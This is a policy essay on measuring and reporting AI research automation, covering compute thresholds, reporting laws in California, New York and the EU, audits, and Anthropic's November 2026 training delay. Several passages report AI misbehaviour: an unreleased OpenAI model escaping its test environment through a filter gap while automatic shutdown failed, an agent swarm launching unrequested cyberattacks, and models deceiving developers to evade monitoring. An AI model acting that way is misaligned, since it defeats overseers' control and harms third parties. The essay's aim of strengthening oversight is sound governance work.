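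A company with a million modern AI chips could train a model with 10^26 operations in about a month using a tenth of its capacity, and outsiders watching its electricity use would probably not notice. This is a rough estimate that assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), called Kaplan's figure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the most powerful ones may have used more. That qualification is fair but may not hold for long, because the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

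*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. On that estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A trigger set at a fixed number of operations, like those in some laws, would miss increasingly capable models unless someone kept lowering it. If AI doubled the pace of this research, efficiency would rise 36-fold in a year, and the trigger would go out of date fastest during the acceleration it was meant to detect.

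The sixfold figure is uncertain, partly because some improvements help much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. An academic group that could afford only the small run would conclude that the technique hardly mattered. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data on how their improvements perform at different scales, since they can afford the large runs needed to measure this.

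Data on computing power would still be useful. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with few chips cannot run many automated researchers or experiments. Chip and data-centre records would not show when research automation had taken off, but governments could use them to decide which companies to inspect, much as seismologists used the history of the San Andreas Fault to decide where to put their instruments.

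### Measures that need company data

Most proposals for measuring research automation directly therefore rely on companies sharing their records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues, for example, suggest measures such as tracking how researchers spend their time.

In the most detailed recent proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want each company to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make its AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. They designed the scheme to help slow AI development, but the logs could also reveal research automation. A company handing research over to AI would probably run more and more coding agents internally, and those jobs would have their own entries.

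Sorting the jobs is the weak point. Larsen and Dean admit that work that improves capabilities is hard to define and that many cases are borderline. A company under pressure to report a low figure could describe an experiment as safety research. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic version would not withstand such pressure, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

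For the company with a million chips, even 6% would be 60,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. An audit with that margin of error could show that a company had halved its research budget, but it could not rule out one hidden training run on the scale of a recent Claude model.

Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have each published figures for another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly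 in how much research they can do.

Records of human review would show whether people are keeping up with checking AI's work, which neither loss nor computing budgets can show. A company could track the share of AI-written code that a person reads before using it, and the time spent on each change. The Decoder reports that the amount of text AI produces for each OpenAI researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6 Sol. If it exactly doubled and researchers spent the same total time checking it, they would spend half as long on each page. More text doesn't necessarily mean more progress, however, since a model may just be wordier.

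| Measure | What it would show | What outsiders need from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Ability on tasks with checkable answers | Access to the model |
| Expert review of AI-written research | Ability on open-ended questions | Access to the model |
| Randomised trials like METR's | How much a model speeds up people's work | Access to the model |
| Chips and data centres | How much research a company could run | Nothing, for a rough estimate |
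| Computing budget | How much capacity goes to research and to AI agents | Logs, and an audit of them |
| Staff time | Which research tasks people still do | Staff records or surveys |
| Human review | Whether people are keeping up with AI's work | Records of code and its reviewers |
| Pretraining loss | Progress in the first stage of training | Results for unreleased models |

Combining several of these measures would make them harder to distort. If a company reported little automation, but its logs recorded a steep rise in computing power for coding agents and its staff had almost stopped writing code, an auditor would have good reason to question the report.

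Even with access to company records, outsiders would still disagree about how to interpret much of the evidence. For its October investigation, METR saw Anthropic's data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. But METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

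## What the law makes AI companies report, and proposals for government triggers

METR could study Anthropic's records in October 2026 because Anthropic agreed to show them. Governments can require such reporting, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that do so for the most capable AI models. These laws mostly cover accidents and released models. A company that handed most of its research to an unreleased model might not have to tell any official for months, if at all.

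### Two state laws and the EU's AI Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release the model.

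The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definitions as California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an enforcement office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

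The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The act gives little detail, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the part on severe risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

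The act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure after becoming aware of it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Any developer of a frontier model | Any developer of a frontier model | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
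| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; two days under the code for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
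| Regular reports on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule | None on a fixed schedule |
| Public access | None to the reports; yearly anonymised account of incidents from 2027 | None to the reports; yearly anonymised account of incidents from 2028 | Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other information |
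| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws define four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or injury, one after a loss of control over a model and the other after unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The fourth, which requires no harm, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows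 a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. A $1 million fine cannot deter concealment worth more than $1 million, even if detection is certain, under the deterrence condition used for Volkswagen. A company might still fear the publicity of a lawsuit by the attorney general, and several violations could bring several fines. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at €300 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion.

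### Federal requests and unfinished bills

The federal government has asked companies to volunteer information about their models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order under which companies may give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order doesn't let the government approve or block a release.

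Officials finished the framework for these reviews by their deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished the following month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a trigger for research automation.

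Congress could override the state laws. On 4 June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Illinois had recently passed a bill of its own (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

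After criticism of the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override less state law. Senators have been negotiating a separate bill that would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks in mid-September, when the bill had no published text. The state laws stand until Congress passes one of these bills.

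### An unreleased model that does most of the engineering

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue operates in California and New York, sells older models in Europe and has signed the EU code. On 1 March 2027 it finds that a new model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, does 70% of the company's research engineering. The company doesn't plan to release the model. There has been no accident, and the model has done what its users asked.

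In California, the company has no incident to report. It also doesn't have to publish a report on the model, because the law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. But it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the last summary went out on 28 February, the next is due at the end of May.

That summary might not mention the finding. It has to cover catastrophic risk, and the company might conclude that a model that writes research code is unlikely to kill 50 people. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about the risk, but it does not specifically require a company to report how much of its research is done by AI.

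The company's own framework might require more. If the company had promised in it to notify officials once AI did half of the engineering, breaking that promise could bring a penalty under SB 53. However, the company sets the thresholds in its framework and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York would receive a similar summary around the same date. Its office may share such summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's law provides for sharing only incident reports and reports from employees. New York also requires each large developer to name a contact for official inquiries, much as the revised rules on disease outbreaks required of countries.

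The company probably has no duty to report the model itself to the EU. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to the text in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The model also works as intended, so there is no serious incident to report. The act defines one as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of several harms, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025).

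The code, written by Samwald and colleagues, comes closer to requiring a report, because it asks signatories to assess risks during development as well as after release. They must run simple evaluations at trigger points of their own choosing, which may be based on time, computing power or the stage of development. Each signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached.

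A signatory must reassess its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it will materially change how it develops models and can reasonably foresee that the change will make the risks unacceptable. Handing 70% of the engineering to AI is plainly a material change, but the company judges whether it makes the risks unacceptable. If the company decides that it does and updates its framework, it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. If the company decides that it doesn't, the AI Office might hear nothing until a later update or until the company prepares to sell the model.

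If the model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train, the company would not owe either state a summary of its use. It would not be unusual for a leading model to fall below the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and risks covering too many models. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the code warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years, although they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definition, but changing it would take another law.

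### Reporting an accident and reporting a capability

The table compares the hypothetical finding with two more dramatic events.

| Event | California | New York | EU, for a signatory of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model does most of the research engineering | Possibly in the next quarterly summary | Possibly in the next quarterly summary | Possibly in an updated framework |
| The model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which shows a higher catastrophic risk | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Probably no report unless serious harm follows |
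| A released model attacks a power grid on its own and causes $2 billion of damage | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within two days |

Accidents are easier to write into law than gains in capability. A power failure has a date, victims and a cost, while AI's share of research might rise from 40% to 70% over several months without anyone agreeing on the day it became important. A duty to report every gain would also give officials too many reports to handle, since the companies improve their models constantly. But a law that requires reports only after harm cannot give early warning of research automation. Of the four kinds of incident in the state laws, only deception without harm could serve as a precursor.

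A quarterly summary could also come late. If a company's finding is equally likely to come at any point between two summaries, officials will wait six weeks on average and three months at most to learn of it. At the latest growth rate METR has estimated, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months. In Chan and colleagues' runaway scenario, the last three doublings could all fall between two summaries.

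New York's rule for incidents suggests a partial remedy. The 72-hour deadline can start once a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it has not formally reached that conclusion. This makes it harder for a company to delay its report by delaying its assessment, as countries can under the international rules on outbreaks. A legislature could apply the same rule to capabilities, for example by requiring companies to measure AI's share of certain research tasks every month and report within 72 hours whenever it passes an agreed figure. Companies could still dispute the figure, but they could no longer delay a report by putting off the measurement.

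### What employees can report

Employees may notice research automation before the company reports it, and SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

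This would help little in the hypothetical case. Covered employees are those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices that AI now does most of the team's work may not qualify. Other employees keep their general right to report violations, but the company may not have violated anything. A covered employee would also need reasonable cause to believe that the automation posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

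The special protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, so it would not have applied to one like Jiang Yanyong's about SARS in Beijing. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits from their final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In Europe, the code's chairs considered current legal protections limited and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel that accepts anonymous reports.

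If a legislature wanted employees to provide early warning, it would have to protect reports about the extent of automation, whether or not the employees consider the automation dangerous. Officials could then treat such a report as grounds for questioning the company, much as WHO checks outbreak rumours with governments.

### Confidential and public warnings

California's Office of Emergency Services had graded alerts to work from at Parkfield, but SB 53 gives it no grades for AI and does not say how to respond to a worrying summary. The law requires the office to review incident reports but not summaries of internal use, which it must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. A summary could therefore go unread for a time, as Guangdong's report on SARS did, or one official could read it but lack clear authority to act.

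Publishing the details would help competitors and encourage companies to write as little as they can. Keeping them confidential lets officials check an uncertain finding before it moves share prices or sets off a race. But companies may still mislead regulators in private, as Barclays did. Confidentiality also prevents other governments, universities and the public from preparing or pointing out mistakes.

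Confidential reports can leak, and the risk grows with the number of readers. Suppose each official who sees the reports has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others. With 10 readers, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 50 readers, it is about 40%. Keeping the group small protects the company's secrets better, but it may exclude people who could have understood the reports.

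As a compromise, officials could announce a grade, the date and the recommended response but withhold the company's name and methods. This would warn the public while revealing less to rivals. Anonymity would be weak, though, because there are so few leading developers. Even without details, learning that automation had worked at one company could encourage the others to invest more in it.

Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify than keeping companies' reports secret. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish its testing framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out. Secrecy might stop a company from staying just below a trigger, but the companies most likely to reach one already know the rules, so secrecy mainly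 disadvantages everyone else.

### Proposals for a government trigger

The simplest improvement would be to require companies' existing confidential reports to include the indicators that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose. New York may not need another law for this, because its new office can consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Having to answer fixed questions on a fixed date would make it harder for companies to withhold evidence or choose a convenient time to assess it, and confidentiality would limit what rivals learn. But companies would still produce the numbers themselves, and could classify an experiment as human work because a person had approved it, even if AI had done everything else.

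Audits would let someone outside the company check its classification. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have required them twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their later bill calls for independent assessments and covers companies based partly on their AI research spending, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Research spending is a better test for this purpose than the size of a training run, because a company could automate its research with a model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

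In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies, preferred the new bill for its "strong auditing provisions" and narrower override of state law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence.

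Two audits a year may be too few, since time horizons could more than triple between them. A company that knows the date of an audit can finish sensitive work beforehand or postpone it, so auditors would need to make some visits without notice. WHO's inspectors in Beijing made no such visits. The detailed computing logs that Larsen and Dean propose would help auditors check what a company did between visits. Rivals would learn little if the auditors kept the logs secret, but if too much of the summary were redacted, the public would have to trust the auditors' word.

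Standing access would reduce these gaps by letting evaluators see company records and use internal models throughout the year. Stan reports that Amy Klobuchar has insisted in the Senate talks that developers work with government experts to verify and test models, though the negotiators disagree about who should run the tests. The federal order's 30-day review is less useful for research automation because it happens shortly before a release, when the company may already have used the model in its own research for months.

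Evaluators inside a company would be harder to mislead about timing, since they could watch AI's share of the work rise. They would also learn some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so a competitor might try to hire them, and a foreign government might try to recruit or hack them. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may also hesitate to offend it. A law could reduce this reluctance by giving the government, not the company, the right to choose the evaluators and decide what they may publish.

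To be complete alert systems, these measures would also need responses prepared in advance, which Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend. The EU code does something similar within companies by requiring each one to describe the safeguards it would need at each risk tier. The Senate bill would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, but this would not stop a company from using an unreleased model for research.

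A government could act before it was certain of a problem if its first response were inexpensive. Suppose a problem would cause a $10 billion loss unless officials acted in time. A $5 million inspection that would find the problem early enough is worthwhile if the chance of a problem exceeds 0.05%. A $2 billion pause in research is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 20%. Officials could therefore send inspectors after a single odd reading but require much stronger evidence for a pause.

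Fixing a severe response in advance also gives companies more reason to keep measured capabilities low or delay measuring them. A trigger with serious consequences therefore needs evidence that the company does not control alone. If a pause applied only to the company that reported the result, its rivals could catch up, so the company that reported honestly would lose the most. Applying the same limit to every company at the same capability level would be fairer, but officials would need equally good evidence about all of them.

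### The people and money this would need

Governments may struggle to interpret the evidence even if they get it. The EU code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the act to grow to 200. They also complained that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments, because existing staff faced constant urgent deadlines. They recommended a separate foresight unit and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had attracted experts from leading AI companies by hiring faster and paying unusually high salaries for government.

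New York pays for its office by charging large developers a share of the costs. This spares taxpayers, but money alone won't overcome the shortage of specialists. A government may also struggle to keep people whom AI companies want to hire.

Compliance costs would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Obernolte's office says tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators unnecessary paperwork. Exempting smaller companies is reasonable while the most advanced automation is happening at the largest ones, but it would leave a gap in coverage if better algorithms let smaller companies catch up cheaply.

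### Nuclear plants declare their own emergencies

Nuclear power shows that companies can sometimes be trusted to issue warnings about themselves. A US nuclear plant's operator declares its own emergencies, in four grades from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". The triggers include instrument readings, such as radiation levels or the amount of cooling water. The operator agrees on the initial triggers with state and local officials, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves them. Once instruments show that a trigger has been met, the operator must be able to declare the emergency within 15 minutes. It then has another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. The commission also stations its own inspectors at the plants.

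The operator owns the instruments and makes the declaration, but it has little freedom to choose the trigger or the timing. The first 15 minutes start when the readings are available, even if managers haven't yet decided what they mean. An AI law could copy this by requiring agreed measurements, a deadline that starts when the result is available, and access for inspectors to the same records the staff see.

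The comparison is less encouraging about what to measure, because engineers know how a reactor can fail and agree on how to measure radiation, but nobody has an equally good measure of how much of the research AI does. An AI company may also gain a great deal when its AI starts doing the research, whereas a power company gains nothing when its reactor overheats.

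## Anthropic's announced delay of November 2026 and how competitors could read it

When the operator of a nuclear plant declares an emergency, officials know which kinds of instrument reading could have caused it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model, but he did not attribute the decision to any reading or event. Competitors had to guess what the delay revealed about Anthropic's technology and decide whether to slow down too or try to catch up.

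### A precaution without a trigger

Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower development for two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

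*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described three measures Anthropic had already taken voluntarily to slow its own work.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January at the earliest | Smaller-scale research and sales of current models |
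| Release pause | General release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Access to current models |
| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later models | The same research with older models |

Anthropic delayed training to give itself time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that make its models more capable. The Chinese financial news outlet Yicai reports in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

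*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it met at the time, and that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He also did not present the delay as a consequence of the research automation threshold that Anthropic had declared met on 10 November, so Anthropic announced a response without what a flood alert system would call a trigger.

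OpenAI's pauses that year were easier for competitors to interpret than Anthropic's delay, because the published accounts were more specific than Anthropic's announcement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (Luo, 2026), a Beijing News commentary, explains that an agent trying to identify the author of some articles found a gap in the filters around its training environment and used it to question a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the training by hand. A rival could use this account to check its own filters and shutdown procedure.

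The release pause also makes Anthropic harder to observe. If it uses new models internally without releasing them, published test results will fall further behind its real capabilities.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this assumes Anthropic's other research and development continues. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

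A simplified calculation shows how a company can make up for lost time. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the estimate used earlier for computing thresholds, six weeks of research makes training about 23% more efficient (6^(42/365) ≈ 1.23). If that gain applies fully to a 90-day training run, the run takes 73 days, and the company recovers 17 of the 42 days lost. If research moves twice as fast, the company recovers about 30 days, which leaves a delay of 12. The forecasters' figure is much smaller than even those 12 days, presumably because a company can also improve its AI in ways that don't depend on one pretraining run.

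The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives. The table shows the paper's results beside Lifland's medians. Amodei proposes that governments require the longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

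| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that companies keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

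The 14-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to each new generation of models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which six more generations are needed. Stopping all capabilities research during each wait would then delay superintelligence by 84 days. The modelled delay is less than half that because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

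Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months and made no progress for six weeks, a rival working at its normal pace would close nearly half the gap. If the delay really sets Anthropic back two or three days, the rival would close about 3% of it.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A product that arrives six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, even if the delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities. The delay could still improve safety if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal, but the forecasters' figure does not measure that benefit.

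### Reactions on the record

Later the same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new capability threshold. The essay supports slowing down but is weak evidence that Anthropic's delay changed OpenAI's plans. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions OpenAI's September pause but no new one to match Anthropic's.

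OpenAI's interest in coordination also predates both of Amodei's essays. On 11 September, Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei's first essay appeared the next day. Altman backed it and accepted that slowing down would have a downside, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, called the essay a step in the right direction.

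Those were reactions to a general proposal. Neither Lotz nor ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports any response to the November delay itself from Google DeepMind, Meta or a Chinese developer. Amodei credits the White House with an accord that recommends placing evaluators inside AI companies, and with a hotline to China for reporting incidents, but both came before the delay, so they can't be reactions to it.

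Investors did not treat the delay as bad news. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have contributed, but a bank that admitted in 2008 to falling short of its own standards could hardly have expected its shares to rise like that. Customers may feel differently. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that earlier pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down had worried some startups that buy their models.

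Critics mostly wanted Anthropic to go further. Häggström had compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to Anthropic's whole strategy, because a company that races to set a good example also induces others to race.

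Some doubted the motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written in September, Karpf (2026) accepted that regulation was needed but pointed out that the man proposing to pace the industry ran the company that was winning. Luo similarly argued that a slowdown that applied equally to everyone could preserve Anthropic and OpenAI's lead.

### What a rival might conclude

The readings in the table below are conjecture. No competitor has publicly adopted any of them as its reason for acting.

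| Reading of the delay | What might support it | What a rival might do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a very strong model and can afford to wait | It declared its automation threshold met three weeks earlier | Spend more on automated research |
| Anthropic has a security problem | It wants better protection for its weights | Check its own security, or try to steal the weights before January |
| Anthropic has given others a chance to catch up | Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart | Keep to its schedule or speed up |
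| Anthropic is inviting others to slow down | Amodei asks for industry-wide limits | Match the delay if others do |
| The delay is part of a normal cycle | Work on existing models continues | Ignore it |

The last reading comes from a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, who asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would spend the delay on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the pause was real by watching Anthropic's data centres.

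A rival could believe Amodei's statement that there was no incident and still worry about security. A company that announces it needs stronger protection also tells thieves that its current protection falls short of its own standard. That is a reason to make the improvements before announcing them, or at least the most important ones.

How much the announcement should change a rival's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic has an unusually strong unreleased model. If companies with such models announce a delay half the time and others a quarter of the time, the announcement raises that chance to about 46% (0.15 / 0.325). If both kinds of company are equally likely to announce a delay, the chance stays at 30%. Rivals have too few comparable delays to estimate these rates, so they may rely on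 what they already believed about Anthropic.

If Amodei had said what triggered the delay, rivals would have had fewer explanations to consider. If he had cited a failed security test, they could have discounted the idea that Anthropic was hiding a breakthrough. If he had cited a dangerous capability, he would have warned the public more clearly but also told rivals what they might be able to build.

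### When racing always pays

The best response to a delay also depends on what each company gains from racing. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to wait for better safeguards or race ahead. The invented scores combine profit and safety; higher is better, and A's score comes first.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, they both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by waiting.

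Suppose an inspector proves to A that B is waiting. A now knows that racing will earn it 5 instead of 3, so the proof gives A no reason to wait.

A penalty could change this. If a government takes P points from any company that races, racing alone is worth 5 − P, and A does better by waiting once P exceeds 2. That is also enough to make waiting better when B races. But if inspectors detect only half of the companies that race, the penalty must exceed 4, by the same reasoning as for Volkswagen. Verification is therefore useful here only because it helps to enforce a penalty.

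Companies that choose each month whether to race or wait can punish each other for racing. Suppose two companies are waiting, and each will race permanently if it discovers that the other has raced. A company that races gains 2 points a month until its rival finds out, then loses 2 points in every later month. If discovery takes one month, waiting is worthwhile when the contest has more than a 50% chance of continuing each month. If discovery takes two months, that chance must be above about 71%. Faster verification therefore makes restraint easier, but not for a company that expects a two-month lead to settle the contest, because it has no reason to fear what its rival does afterwards.

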